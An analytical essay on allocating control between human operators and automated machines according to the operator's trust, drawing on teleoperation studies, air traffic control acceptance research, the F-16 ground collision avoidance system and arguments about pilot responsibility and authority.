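# Should control pass between human and machine according to the operator's trust? The arguments from acceptance and accountability

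## What allocating control by trust means

Trust-based allocation divides control of a machine between a person and the machine's software, and the software's share rises and falls with the person's trust in it. Much of the engineering work concerns remotely driven robots, but the same idea applies to cars, aircraft and other systems that people supervise. The *operator* is the person who supervises the machine, or shares control of it, while it works. Examples include a surgeon guiding a robotic arm, a driver with both hands on the wheel of a partly automated car, and someone in a trailer watching a search robot through its camera.

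### From manual to automatic

A division of control sets how much of the machine's behaviour comes from the operator's commands and how much from the software's. Divisions range from teleoperation, where the motors follow only the joystick, to full autonomy, where the software issues every command and the operator at most watches. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey of the field by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the first "shared control" systems to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Signals to a robot in space took too long for an operator to drive it directly, and no software was reliable enough to work alone, so engineers needed something in between.

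A human and a machine can take turns controlling a system (traded control), or both can issue commands at once and the machine carries out a mixture (blending). *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving experiment with a version of each. In one condition, the driver and the automation both pushed on the same steering wheel. In another, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel with more than a small force, and then it stopped steering entirely.

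Designers usually divide control according to a signal other than trust. The most common is confidence about the operator's goal. When the software assigns a high probability to the cup being the operator's target, it takes over more of the reach. Other signals are the distance to obstacles, the force between human and robot, and the operator's training. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) lists signals like these and mentions trust in only half a sentence. Semeraro, Romeo and colleagues (2024) remark that designers rarely use estimates of trust to change what a machine does during an interaction. Trust-based allocation is therefore uncommon, and anyone arguing for it has to explain what trust adds to the signals engineers already use.

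### Trust, reliance and competence

*Trust* here is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will do the task well when the outcome is uncertain. This narrows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, which most engineers in this area cite. *Reliance* is behaviour, either leaving the task to the machine or taking it back. *Competence* is how well the machine or the human performs the task in a given situation.

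An operator's trust in a machine, their use of it and its competence can easily vary separately, though people often confuse them. Someone in charge of four robots, with only two hands, will leave three of them on automatic without trusting any of them much. A pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may still fly an approach by hand to keep in practice. Lane-keeping software that works well on a dry motorway may work badly in snow, while the driver's trust in it does not change. If that trust fell when it snowed and recovered when the snow melted, it would be *calibrated*. When trust and competence do not match, the operator has either too much trust (overtrust) or too little (undertrust).

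Trust also differs from authority, responsibility and accountability. *Authority* is what a human or machine is allowed to do, including changing how control is divided. *Responsibility* is the duty to see that the task goes well, and *accountability* means answering for the outcome afterwards and bearing the blame. A driver who trusts a car entirely can still be taken to court if it hits someone. In the questionnaire from *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, drivers likewise rated their trust, sense of control and sense of responsibility as separate items.

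### From a signal to a share of control

A trust-based system needs a signal, an estimate and a rule.

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask operators to rate how far they trust the machine. But they can't fill in a questionnaire every few seconds while driving a robot, so *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses behaviour instead. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen while a robot scouted ahead and recommended light or heavy armour. Each time a participant followed or rejected the recommendation, the software revised the probability that this person was in a state of "high" or "low" trust. Inferring trust from compliance is an assumption, and the paper presents it as one. The software used the result to decide how much information to display, while the human kept every decision. Designers can also infer trust from interventions,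 such as grabbing the wheel, or estimate it from the machine's performance alone, on the theory that trust follows success and failure.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, show what an estimate built on performance looks like. In its simplest form their equation is

T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G·w

where T[k] is the operator's trust at step k, on a scale from 0 to 100%, P[k] is the machine's performance at that step, and w stands for conditions that stay fixed during the session. A, B and G are numbers fitted to data: A says how much of the old trust carries over, B how strongly performance moves it. The equation has one set of numbers for performance above a threshold and another for performance below it, so that a failure can cost more trust than a success earns. To fit the numbers, the researchers had 51 people supervise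 simulated robots searching a square of 50 by 50 kilometres for 30 survivors. Each participant set how widely the robots spread out (a wide formation covers ground faster, a narrow one detects survivors better), and the study recorded how trust responded to the robots' performance. The aim was to follow a supervisor's trust with very few questionnaires. The experiment therefore tests an equation for trust, and nobody's share of control depended on it.

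The rule is the part that turns an estimate into control. The usual form for blending is

u = a(T)·u_machine + (1 − a(T))·u_human

Here u is the command sent to the motors, such as a speed and a direction, u_machine is the command the software computes, and u_human is the command the operator gives. T is the estimate of trust, and a(T) is the machine's share of control, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on T. The operator gets the remainder. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) gives the same formula with a plain weight in place of a(T), where 0 means the user is teleoperating the robot and 1 means the robot is fully autonomous. Suppose the operator commands 0.2 metres per second with a joystick and the software computes 0.8. The robot moves at 0.35 metres per second if the machine's share is 0.25, and at 0.65 if it is 0.75.

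Every design choice is a choice about the function a(T). It can rise linearly with trust, or jump from 0 to 1 at some level of trust, which turns blending into traded control. Its maximum can also be below 1. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), where confidence about the user's goal sets the share, caps the robot's share at 0.8 because earlier studies had found that users want to keep some control and be able to correct the robot.

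Blending can also fail badly. If the operator steers left around a pillar, the software steers right around it, and each has half the control, the robot drives into the pillar. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026) report in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* that manual control of their robot succeeded in 83% of attempts, while a fixed half-and-half blend succeeded in 10%. Setting the robot's share by confidence about the operator's goal gave 44%, still far below manual control, because the software could know what the operator wanted and be unable to do it. Success reached 92% only when the share also depended on an estimate of the robot's own capability. Their system does not use trust, but the result implies that any signal that controls the share, including trust, has to carry information about whether the machine can do the job.

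Under a trust-based rule, the machine's share of control also affects the operator's trust. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that systems which often override the user without clear justification erode trust. The rule would respond by reducing the machine's share, which removes the irritation but also gives the machine fewer chances to perform well in front of the operator.

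### A worked example in teleoperation

*A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems* (Saeidi, Wagner and Wang, 2017) describes the clearest example of the whole chain. An operator drives a mobile robot through a haptic device, a control stick that can push back against the hand. The software computes a value for the operator's trust in the robot and scales both the manual and the autonomous commands by a function of that value. The blending formula above is the simplest rule of this type. A second value, called robot-to-human trust, is a score for the operator and sets how strongly the stick pushes back. Changing these weights during driving could make the robot or the stick unstable, so the design includes a mathematical guarantee, called passivity, that the system never puts out more energy than it takes in.

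When thirty people tried it, task performance was 12.8% higher and workload 10.7% lower than with a version in which operators allocated autonomy by hand. The researchers claim in their abstract that operators were also more satisfied and reported 10.1% more trust than with an "optimal" allocation method, but they don't claim better performance than that method. This is roughly what a defender of trust-based control should hope for, since the argument from acceptance never needed trust to be the best guide to performance. The drop in workload may owe little to the sharing of control, because the stick's push also changed with the robot-to-human score to spare the operator physical effort.

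A more basic question is whose trust the software computes. Wang (2017), one of the scheme's designers, separates subjective trust from "objective trust", or trustworthiness, in the slides *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*. Operators with improper trust hand over too much or too little, and Wang offers objective, computed measures as the remedy. On that reading, T is at least partly a model of how far a level-headed operator *would* trust the robot, given its recent performance. This makes the scheme safer against an operator's mistakes, but it weakens any claim that the scheme defers to the operator, because the share of control does not change when a person distrusts the robot for reasons outside the model. Later arguments about accountability and endorsement depend on the operator's actual attitude, so they give less support to a T computed from the robot's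 record.

Later work has kept the two-way design. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) describes a controller that estimates trust in both directions and adjusts the degree of automation continuously. Twenty participants reported 14.3% less workload and 9.9% better usability with it than with a controller that switched between full automation and none. The comparison supports gradual changes over abrupt ones, but a gradual rule based on another signal might have done as well. Some of the newest work only estimates trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) infers trust from how people use a delivery robot, finds that they are more likely to let it run autonomously when trust is high, and leaves a policy for managing that trust to a later experiment. There is therefore evidence that software can estimate trust, but the evidence that allocating control by trust works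 comes from a few small studies. Small studies are normal in this field. Among the user studies with more than two participants that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed, the median had ten.

### Veto and licence, inferred and expressed

If control depends on trust in both directions, the operator's trust serves as a *veto* when it is low, taking control away from the machine, and as a *licence* when it is high, giving the machine more control.

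Suppose that tests support a machine share of 0.6 in a corridor. The operator sees the robot clip a door frame, trust drops, and a(T) falls to 0.2. A veto lowers the machine's share to 0.2. After a week of clean runs, a(T) rises to 0.9. If trust works as a licence, the machine's share rises to 0.9 as well. If trust works only as a veto, the share returns only to 0.6. Mistaken distrust reduces the machine's help in both designs, but mistaken confidence extends its control beyond what the tests support only where trust is a licence. A plain blending rule uses trust as both a veto and a licence, so a good result for the rule as a whole cannot show which use produced it.

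How the system learns of the operator's attitude also matters. An operator can *express* it. In the driving experiment above, turning the wheel with a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres cut the automation's authority to zero, and the automation regained it once the driver had eased off for more than a second. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a user who sees that the robot has identified the right goal can instead give it full control by letting go of the input device. The assistive arm in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* lets users set the robot's share of control at any point in the task.

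The software can also *infer* trust from behaviour that had some other purpose. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that multiplies the driver's steering input by the automation's and adds up the product over a short interval. If the two steer in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the driver gets the larger share of control. If they steer the same way, the sum is positive and the automation takes more. The paper calls this cooperation, not trust, but a designer would infer trust from this sort of signal. That inference could be wrong, because the driver and the automation may steer the same way only because the road bends. The automation would still take more of the steering, even though the driver had not asked it to.

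Control can be allocated according to trust either by letting the operator flip a switch or by computing the allocation from an estimate of the operator's trust. An operator who flips a switch has made a decision and can later explain it and answer for it, whereas one whose share of control changed because the estimate crossed some value may not know that anything happened. An argument that the operator ought to decide therefore supports the switch much more directly than the estimate. However, operators in the experiment by Saeidi and colleagues did better with computed allocation than when they allocated control themselves, so insisting on the switch can worsen performance.

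One argument for dividing control according to trust is that operators switch off automation they distrust, so a machine that gives up some control when trust falls may keep helping when one with a fixed share would be switched off. A second is that the person who answers for the outcome should decide who is in control, and that person's trust continuously indicates what they would decide. A third is that human control means little unless the operator knowingly accepts how control is divided. The main objection is that operators' trust often doesn't match what the machine can do, so a rule that follows trust will sometimes give control to the operator or the machine when the other is better at the task.

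## Operators switch off automation they distrust

Most operators can refuse a machine's help. A pilot can pull a circuit breaker, a driver can press a button on the dashboard, and a doctor can click past a warning about a prescription. The argument from acceptance starts there:

1. Automation helps only while it is in use.
2. Operators use automation less when they distrust it.
3. A system that takes more control than its operator accepts can therefore achieve less than a system that takes less.

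The conclusion supports any machine that operators will tolerate, and a designer might achieve that by improving the alarm or training operators for a week. A defender of trust-based allocation also has to argue that the machine should estimate the operator's trust during the work and adjust its share of control to match.

A system that operators leave on can prevent more hazards than a stronger one they often switch off. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong system prevents 95% of hazards while it is on, but its operators keep it on only 40% of the time. It prevents 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, of all hazards. A milder system that prevents 80% of hazards while it is on, and stays on 90% of the time, prevents 72%.

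These sums assume that hazards arrive at the same rate whether the system is on or off, but operators don't switch it off at random. If they turn the strong system off mainly in quiet stretches, the 40% of the time when it is on might contain 80% of the hazards. It would then prevent 76% of them, slightly more than the milder system. If they turn it off when the work gets difficult, because that is when it interferes most, the same 40% might contain only a quarter of the hazards, and the system would prevent about 24%. A low rate of use is therefore weak evidence of how many hazards the system prevents unless we also know when operators switch it off.

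### False alarms

In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) call the neglect or underuse of automation *disuse*. They name false alarms as a common cause, and attribute many false alarms to designers ignoring the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs.

Suppose a warning system makes 100,000 checks, and a real hazard is present in 1 in every 1,000. The system detects 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It therefore catches 99 of the 100 hazards and gives 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. The operator hears 5,094 alarms, and only 99 of them, about 2%, are true.

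Better detection hardly helps, because even a system that caught every hazard would still be right in only about 2% of its alarms. To make half the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, which usually means missing more real hazards.

An operator who doubts each alarm from this system has calibrated trust, because each alarm is 98% likely to be false. Turning the system off can still be a mistake. If checking an alarm is enough to avert the accident, checking is worthwhile whenever the accident would be more than about 51 times as bad as having to check. A rule based only on the operator's trust doesn't distinguish an accurate low opinion of the alarms from a mistaken decision to silence them.

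Crews have silenced warnings with fatal results. In January 1987 a set of Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Investigators found tape over the whistle meant to alert the locomotive crew, but the tape was only part of the explanation because the engineer had also been smoking marijuana. Distrust played a clearer part in May 2012, when a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. The terrain warning had sounded repeatedly in the last minute, and the captain turned it off because he thought the terrain database was faulty. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the crew could have cleared the mountain by pulling up within 24 seconds of the first warning.

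Disuse is also common in routine work. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so an override is weaker evidence of lost benefit than a disabled alarm. Cars allow a clearer comparison, because a driver can keep one warning on and turn another off. For a 2016 study, Ian Reagan and Anne McCartt checked Hondas at dealers' service centres and found the lane departure warning on in about a third of the cars and the forward collision warning on in all but one. Drivers were objecting to a warning that sounds whenever a car drifts over a line, usually harmlessly, rather than to automation in general.

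### How closely use follows trust

The best evidence that distrust lowers use comes from simulated factories. In *Trust in Automation. Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with a pump they could leave on automatic or control by hand. People who trusted the pump more used the automatic setting more and watched the pump less. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the pump, even when the error did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump also spread to its other functions, but not to separate equipment.

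This supports the argument from acceptance, because people gave up useful automation over harmless mistakes. But if a rule based on trust cut the pump's share of control after every visible but harmless error, it would reproduce the operator's overreaction. That would be an improvement only if the operator would otherwise have turned the pump off altogether.

John Lee and Moray, in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), found that operators' use of automation depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand (self-confidence). They generally chose automatic control when trust was higher than self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower. A statistical model that combined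 the two ratings with each person's bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in their use of automatic control.

The share in the blending formula should then depend on T − S, trust minus self-confidence, rather than on T alone. Two operators might both rate their trust in the machine at 60 out of 100, but the one who rates their own skill at 40 leaves it on, while the one who rates their own skill at 80 takes over. A rule based on T would give both operators the same share, which would be too small for one or too large for the other. A designer can add an estimate of self-confidence, but this introduces a second source of error, because people misjudge their own skill as well as the machine's.

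Other experiments found a weaker connection between trust and use. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency for the MITRE Corporation, describes a series by Riley. Students sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the random movements of a marker on a screen, and they could hand the sorting to an automatic system. Riley varied the system's accuracy from 50% to 90%. Only 35% of the students used it under normal conditions, and 50% did when the workload was high. The proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

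If failure lowers trust and low trust lowers use, use should have dropped. Perhaps the failures didn't change the students' trust much, or perhaps the students kept using a system they trusted less because they were busy. In the second case, a machine that inferred trust from use would have overestimated their trust. Either way, workload affected the students' choices and failure did not, so a designer who wants operators to keep automation on has to consider more than trust.

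### What air traffic controllers refuse

Air traffic control is a harder test than a simulated factory, because controllers are skilled professionals whose employers want them to use more automation. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Acceptance in Air Traffic Management*, Marek Bekier looked for the "tipping point" at which controllers stop accepting it. He found that they would accept help with gathering and arranging information, but that their willingness stopped when the software made the decisions. In a later experiment, people who were not controllers had the same tipping point, which suggests that professional pride is not the whole explanation.

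Traditional predictors such as trust and job satisfaction explained only 4% to 7% of the differences in controllers' willingness to accept the proposed tools. That is far below Lee and Moray's 61% to 87%, but the two studies measured different things, so the gap does not show that distrust has little effect on use. Lee and Moray followed people who were operating a machine, seeing it fail, and repeatedly deciding whether to use it. Bekier's controllers answered an online survey about fictitious tools. Trust can affect how people use a familiar machine even if it does little to predict which proposals they would welcome. A rule that shifts control from moment to moment applies to operators already working with the machine, so Lee and Moray's study is the relevant one for it, while the survey is closer to the decision to install the machine at all.

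For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers with an average of 15 years in the job. The controllers' complaints about their present tools were mostly about design. Awkwardness of use made up 45% of the complaints, poor fit with the task 35%, and faults of quality, such as inaccuracy and false alarms, 19%. The controllers enjoyed the core of their work, which was spotting two aircraft on conflicting paths and separating them, and their most frequent complaint about the job was a lack of traffic. They wanted software to remove the dull parts. All 20 denied that automation could do the core tasks better than a person, although the researchers concede they had asked a leading question.

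A trust-based rule would handle several of these objections badly. A controller may find a tool fiddly but believe its answers are excellent. Another may refuse software that resolves conflicts perfectly because they like resolving them themselves. Lowering the software's share of the work after each sign of reluctance would treat a preference about work as a judgement about competence. Even doubts about the answers are hard to interpret. In the first project of the MUFASA research series, controllers rejected 61 of 256 solutions that were replays of their own earlier work, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up study.

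Acceptance can also fall with experience. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017), 40 people learned a computer-based air traffic control task and then did two exercises, one with automation and one without, in a balanced order. After the exercise with automation, they accepted less of it, and their tipping point moved towards manual control. This result counts against the assumption that people resist automation only until they get used to it. It is also the best evidence so far for measuring acceptance continually, because operators may later reject a division of control that they accepted on the first day. But the study measured acceptance rather than trust, and a system that tracked only trust might miss the change.

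### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter worried for decades about whether pilots would accept it. The system, which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and gives control back. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft crashes because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented, or concentrating on something else. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

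The software locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its flight path, and compares it with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre.

The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it not impede the pilot, and their third that it avoid a collision, according to Niedober, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test*, likewise put preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

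That order makes sense for a safety system that pilots can switch off. Pilots had turned off earlier terrain warnings because of nuisance alerts, and a 2005–06 study for the Pentagon found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. Engineers designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98% of such crashes. Recovering slightly later might reduce that protection a little, but a pilot who turns the system off loses all of it.

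The engineers ran flight tests in the late 1990s, with support from Sweden, to find out what pilots would count as a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and started a recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground. The engineers measured it by time instead and found that a single limit worked across aircraft and conditions. A recovery is acceptable if it uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still avoid the ground.

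The 1.5-second limit rules out warnings. An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a warning given within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment would come too late. A machine that acts by itself has no reaction time, so it can act within the limit. Concern for what pilots would accept therefore led the engineers to take control away from them for a few seconds, where earlier systems had only given warnings. The 1.5 seconds also had to cover every error in the terrain map, the navigation and the model of the aircraft's motion. If those errors together needed more time, the software would have to pull up too early and annoy the pilot.

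In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they trusted or distrusted the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also cited its reliability in tests and a manoeuvre that resembled their own training. A display helped them anticipate a recovery by showing two arrows that move towards each other as it approaches. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the same arrows to fly closer to the ground, so a feature that wins acceptance can also encourage overtrust.

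Test pilots are a favourable sample, since they had flown with the system and worked with its engineers. On a ten-level scale of automation, 65% of the test pilots and 80% of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. Niedober and colleagues warned that operational pilots without this experience might still resist.

Pilots resisted the system at first. They disliked giving up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to a profile by the Service to America Medals, which honour federal employees. The profile says that the first life saved, a few weeks after installation, changed many minds. Mark Skoog, who led NASA's work on the system, describes a "complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks in AOPA's *Automation Saves Another Pilot*, though he is not a neutral witness, having campaigned for the system for years. Testing had already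 given pilots some evidence that the system was reliable. By the autumn of 2010 it had made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command.

In a later online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12% reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying. The survey linked their trust to the system's design, what they had learned about it, and the situation. Since most had never experienced a recovery, their trust must have rested largely on training, reputation and other pilots' stories, none of which changes much from second to second. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show how often pilots leave the system on.

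Rescues are better evidence of use, because the system must be on to save a pilot. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since entering service in 2014, NEWSru.co.il reported in December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*. She was announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, and the company's own page gives the same count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The US Navy is also preparing to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

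### Acceptable design or continuous adjustment

The F-16 supports the argument from acceptance about as well as a single case can. Pilots had turned off warnings they found annoying, engineers put acceptance ahead of performance, and the resulting system has saved lives. But nobody estimated a pilot's trust during flight. Terrain and flight path trigger every recovery, regardless of how the pilot feels about the system.

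A trust estimate could hardly have helped in the emergencies the system exists for. Popular Science's *Two Fighter Pilots Passed Out Over Nevada Last Year* describes how the software saved two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness in January and July 2020. An unconscious pilot has no current level of trust to measure. Software that inferred trust from a lack of resistance would register unconsciousness as trust, and software that relied on the pilot's record might fail to intervene because of a complaint made the week before. A disoriented pilot poses a worse problem, because that pilot may be confident in a mistaken sense of which way is up and, by Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, would then insist on manual control.

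Even so, the pilots' attitudes did shape how much authority the software has. Engineers measured in advance what a group of pilots would tolerate, then fixed the limit at 1.5 seconds. The argument from acceptance gives designers a good reason to do this. Whether they should also keep measuring each operator's attitude during the work, and adjust the machine's share of control whenever that attitude changes, depends on how much the extra adjustment would gain.

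The invented figures from the beginning allow a rough comparison. Suppose an operator accepts the strong system 40% of the time, accepts only the mild one for another 50%, and turns everything off for the remaining 10%. A machine that always chose the right setting would prevent 0.40 × 95% + 0.50 × 80%, or 78%, of hazards. Replacing the strong system with the more acceptable mild one raises prevention from 38% to 72%, a gain of 34 percentage points, and perfect adjustment adds 6 more. If the software wrongly chose the strong setting for just a tenth of the time, and the operator turned it off for that period, the total would fall to 70%, less than the mild system prevents alone.

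Adjustment looks much better if the mild setting is weak. If the mild setting prevented only 40% of hazards, using it alone would prevent 36% overall, while a machine that always chose the right setting would prevent 58%. The case for moment-to-moment allocation is strongest when the operator's tolerance varies during the work and every setting they would always accept gives up a lot of protection. The F-16's engineers avoided this trade-off because they found one setting that was both effective and acceptable. The designer of a remotely driven robot may not find one, because the robot faces clutter, delays and changing tasks.

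Evidence for continuous adjustment would have to come from operators who can actually switch the machine off. An experimenter could give some of them a machine whose share of control follows their trust and others a machine with a carefully chosen fixed share, then compare how long each group leaves the machine on and how well the work goes. The teleoperation experiment by Saeidi and colleagues is encouraging, but a good result in a short trial doesn't show that operators would leave a machine on for months, and in Riley's experiments use stayed the same when the automation's performance collapsed.

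The argument also supports a veto better than a licence. If an operator would otherwise switch the machine off, the designer has a reason to reduce its share of control, so acceptance can justify a veto. A licence is harder to justify, because once an operator is content to leave the machine on, acceptance gives no reason to extend its control as trust rises further. The exception is a machine that people abandon because it does too little to be worth the trouble, as some of the controllers' complaints about their tools suggest may happen. Giving such a machine more to do could keep it in use.

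## The person who answers for the outcome should decide who is in control

When a partly automated car hits a pedestrian, the police interview the driver. No court can fine the software or send it to prison, so a person has to answer for what it did, and the operator is the nearest one. According to the argument from accountability, this gives operators a claim to authority:

1. Holding people responsible for what they could not control is unfair, and it weakens their motive to take care.
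2. Courts, employers and the public hold operators responsible for what happens while they share control with a machine.
3. Operators should therefore have authority over the division of control.

An example with numbers illustrates the point about motive. Suppose a crash would cost a driver £100,000, and careful driving lowers the chance of one from 2 in 10,000 trips to 1 in 10,000. Taking care is worth £10 a trip to the driver. If the software does all the steering and the driver can't stop it, a crash is just as likely whether the driver watches the road or reads a novel, so care is worth nothing to the driver, however heavy the penalty. A driver who understood this might refuse to use the software, even if it drove well.

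Unlike the argument from acceptance, the argument from accountability applies even to operators who would never switch the machine off. But its conclusion is about authority and doesn't involve trust. A defender of trust-based allocation must also show that an operator's trust is a good enough substitute for the operator's decision.

### The pilot in command

Aviation has the most developed version of the argument. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for NASA, Billings (1991) assumed that pilots would remain ultimately responsible for safety. He noted that American regulations give the pilot in command "essentially unlimited authority" to fulfil that responsibility. He concluded that pilots must take an active part in the flight to stay in command of it, and that they need information to take part. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave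 predictably. The automation should monitor the pilot too, and each should have information about the other's goals.

A rule that follows inferred trust fits these requirements badly. Pilots who can't see the current estimate of their trust can't predict when the machine's share of control will change. Displaying the estimate would help, but it would also give them one more thing to watch. Billings's requirement that machines monitor people gives designers a reason to measure what operators do. However, he wanted the monitoring to catch human mistakes, which is very different from using it to set how much control the human gets.

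Billings's second reason for keeping pilots in command was that they were good at the job. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, such as the engine that broke apart on a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989. If machines came to do these things better, the pilot's responsibility would be the only one of his two reasons left.

The regulation he relied on is still in force. Under eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The rule states responsibility and authority together without deriving either from the other. Speciale and Venhuizen, in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs*, note that the regulations often don't settle who is in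 command when the cockpit has more than one pilot. A trust-based system would face the same problem, because the pilot whose hands are on the controls, and whose trust is easiest to infer, may not be the one who answers for the flight.

Courts have held pilots responsible for how they divide control with the autopilot, as well as for their flying. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of lawsuits over autopilots, describe *Klein v. United States*, in which a small plane crashed while landing in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court blamed the pilot, partly for not using an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. This is about the best legal support the argument could have, because if a court can penalise someone for choosing the wrong division of control, that person ought to have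 been free to make the choice.

### The double bind

In 2002, David Woods and Richard Cook, who studied failures in complex systems such as aviation and medicine, described a "double bind" in which people answer for an outcome but lack the authority to shape it. An operator whose machine is usually right can be in a similar position, even with an off switch. Operators who follow the machine have to answer for its mistakes, but if they overrule it and things go wrong, they have to explain why they ignored a machine with such a good record.

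Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argue that operators need more authority than the power to take over. An autopilot can compensate silently for ice on a wing until it reaches the limit of what it can do. The pilot then takes over late, unprepared, and without the automation's help. Woods and Sarter want operators to be able to direct the automation while it works, so that they don't have to choose between doing the whole job and doing none of it.

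Blending avoids the all-or-nothing choice, which counts in favour of trust-based allocation. But a larger share of control doesn't let the operator give directions. If the operator wants to pass a pillar on the left and the robot's software has planned a route to the right, raising the operator's share from 0.3 to 0.5 doesn't change that route, so the operator also needs a way to change the plan.

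### Responsibility, authority and ability

Frank Flemisch and colleagues (2012), who worked on highly automated cars, added ability to the pair. Their ordering is

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Each term refers to a portion of the control task. Ability includes skill and the means to use it, such as enough time. People should answer only for what they have permission to control, and should have permission to control only what they are able to control.

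Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of authority. *Control authority* is permission to carry out part of the task, such as steering. *Control change authority* is permission to change who does what. A learner driver has control authority over the car, while an instructor with a second set of pedals has control change authority and may take over. The accountability argument is mainly that the person who answers for the outcome should have control change authority.

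Their own project shows how the ordering works. On a clear motorway, both the driver and the car can handle the driving, but only the driver can change the level of automation. The car may suggest a change. The ordering holds because the driver is responsible for the trip and has enough authority and ability to match.

Suppose fog then degrades a sensor, and the car can no longer operate at the highest level of automation. The car now has authority to start handing control back. It prompts the driver to take over, but gives up control only after it detects a sign that the driver has done so, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Without this check, the driver could become responsible for the car while looking at something else.

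Suppose a lorry ahead brakes so hard that the car must begin braking within half a second, but the driver needs a second and a half to react. For that moment the driver has no ability to prevent the crash. By the ordering, the driver should have no authority or responsibility either, and the car should brake by itself. In the project's design the car did take over in such an emergency, but the driver could still override it. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged that the override broke their ordering, but accepted it because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

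The emergency shows how ability limits the accountability argument. Suppose a driver answers for 100% of a manoeuvre, has authority over 40% of it, and could handle 70%. The argument supports giving the driver more authority, but the ordering limits authority to what the driver can handle, so it can rise only to 70%. The other 30% of the responsibility has to go to somebody else, because giving the driver more authority would not make it fair to hold them responsible for what they can't handle.

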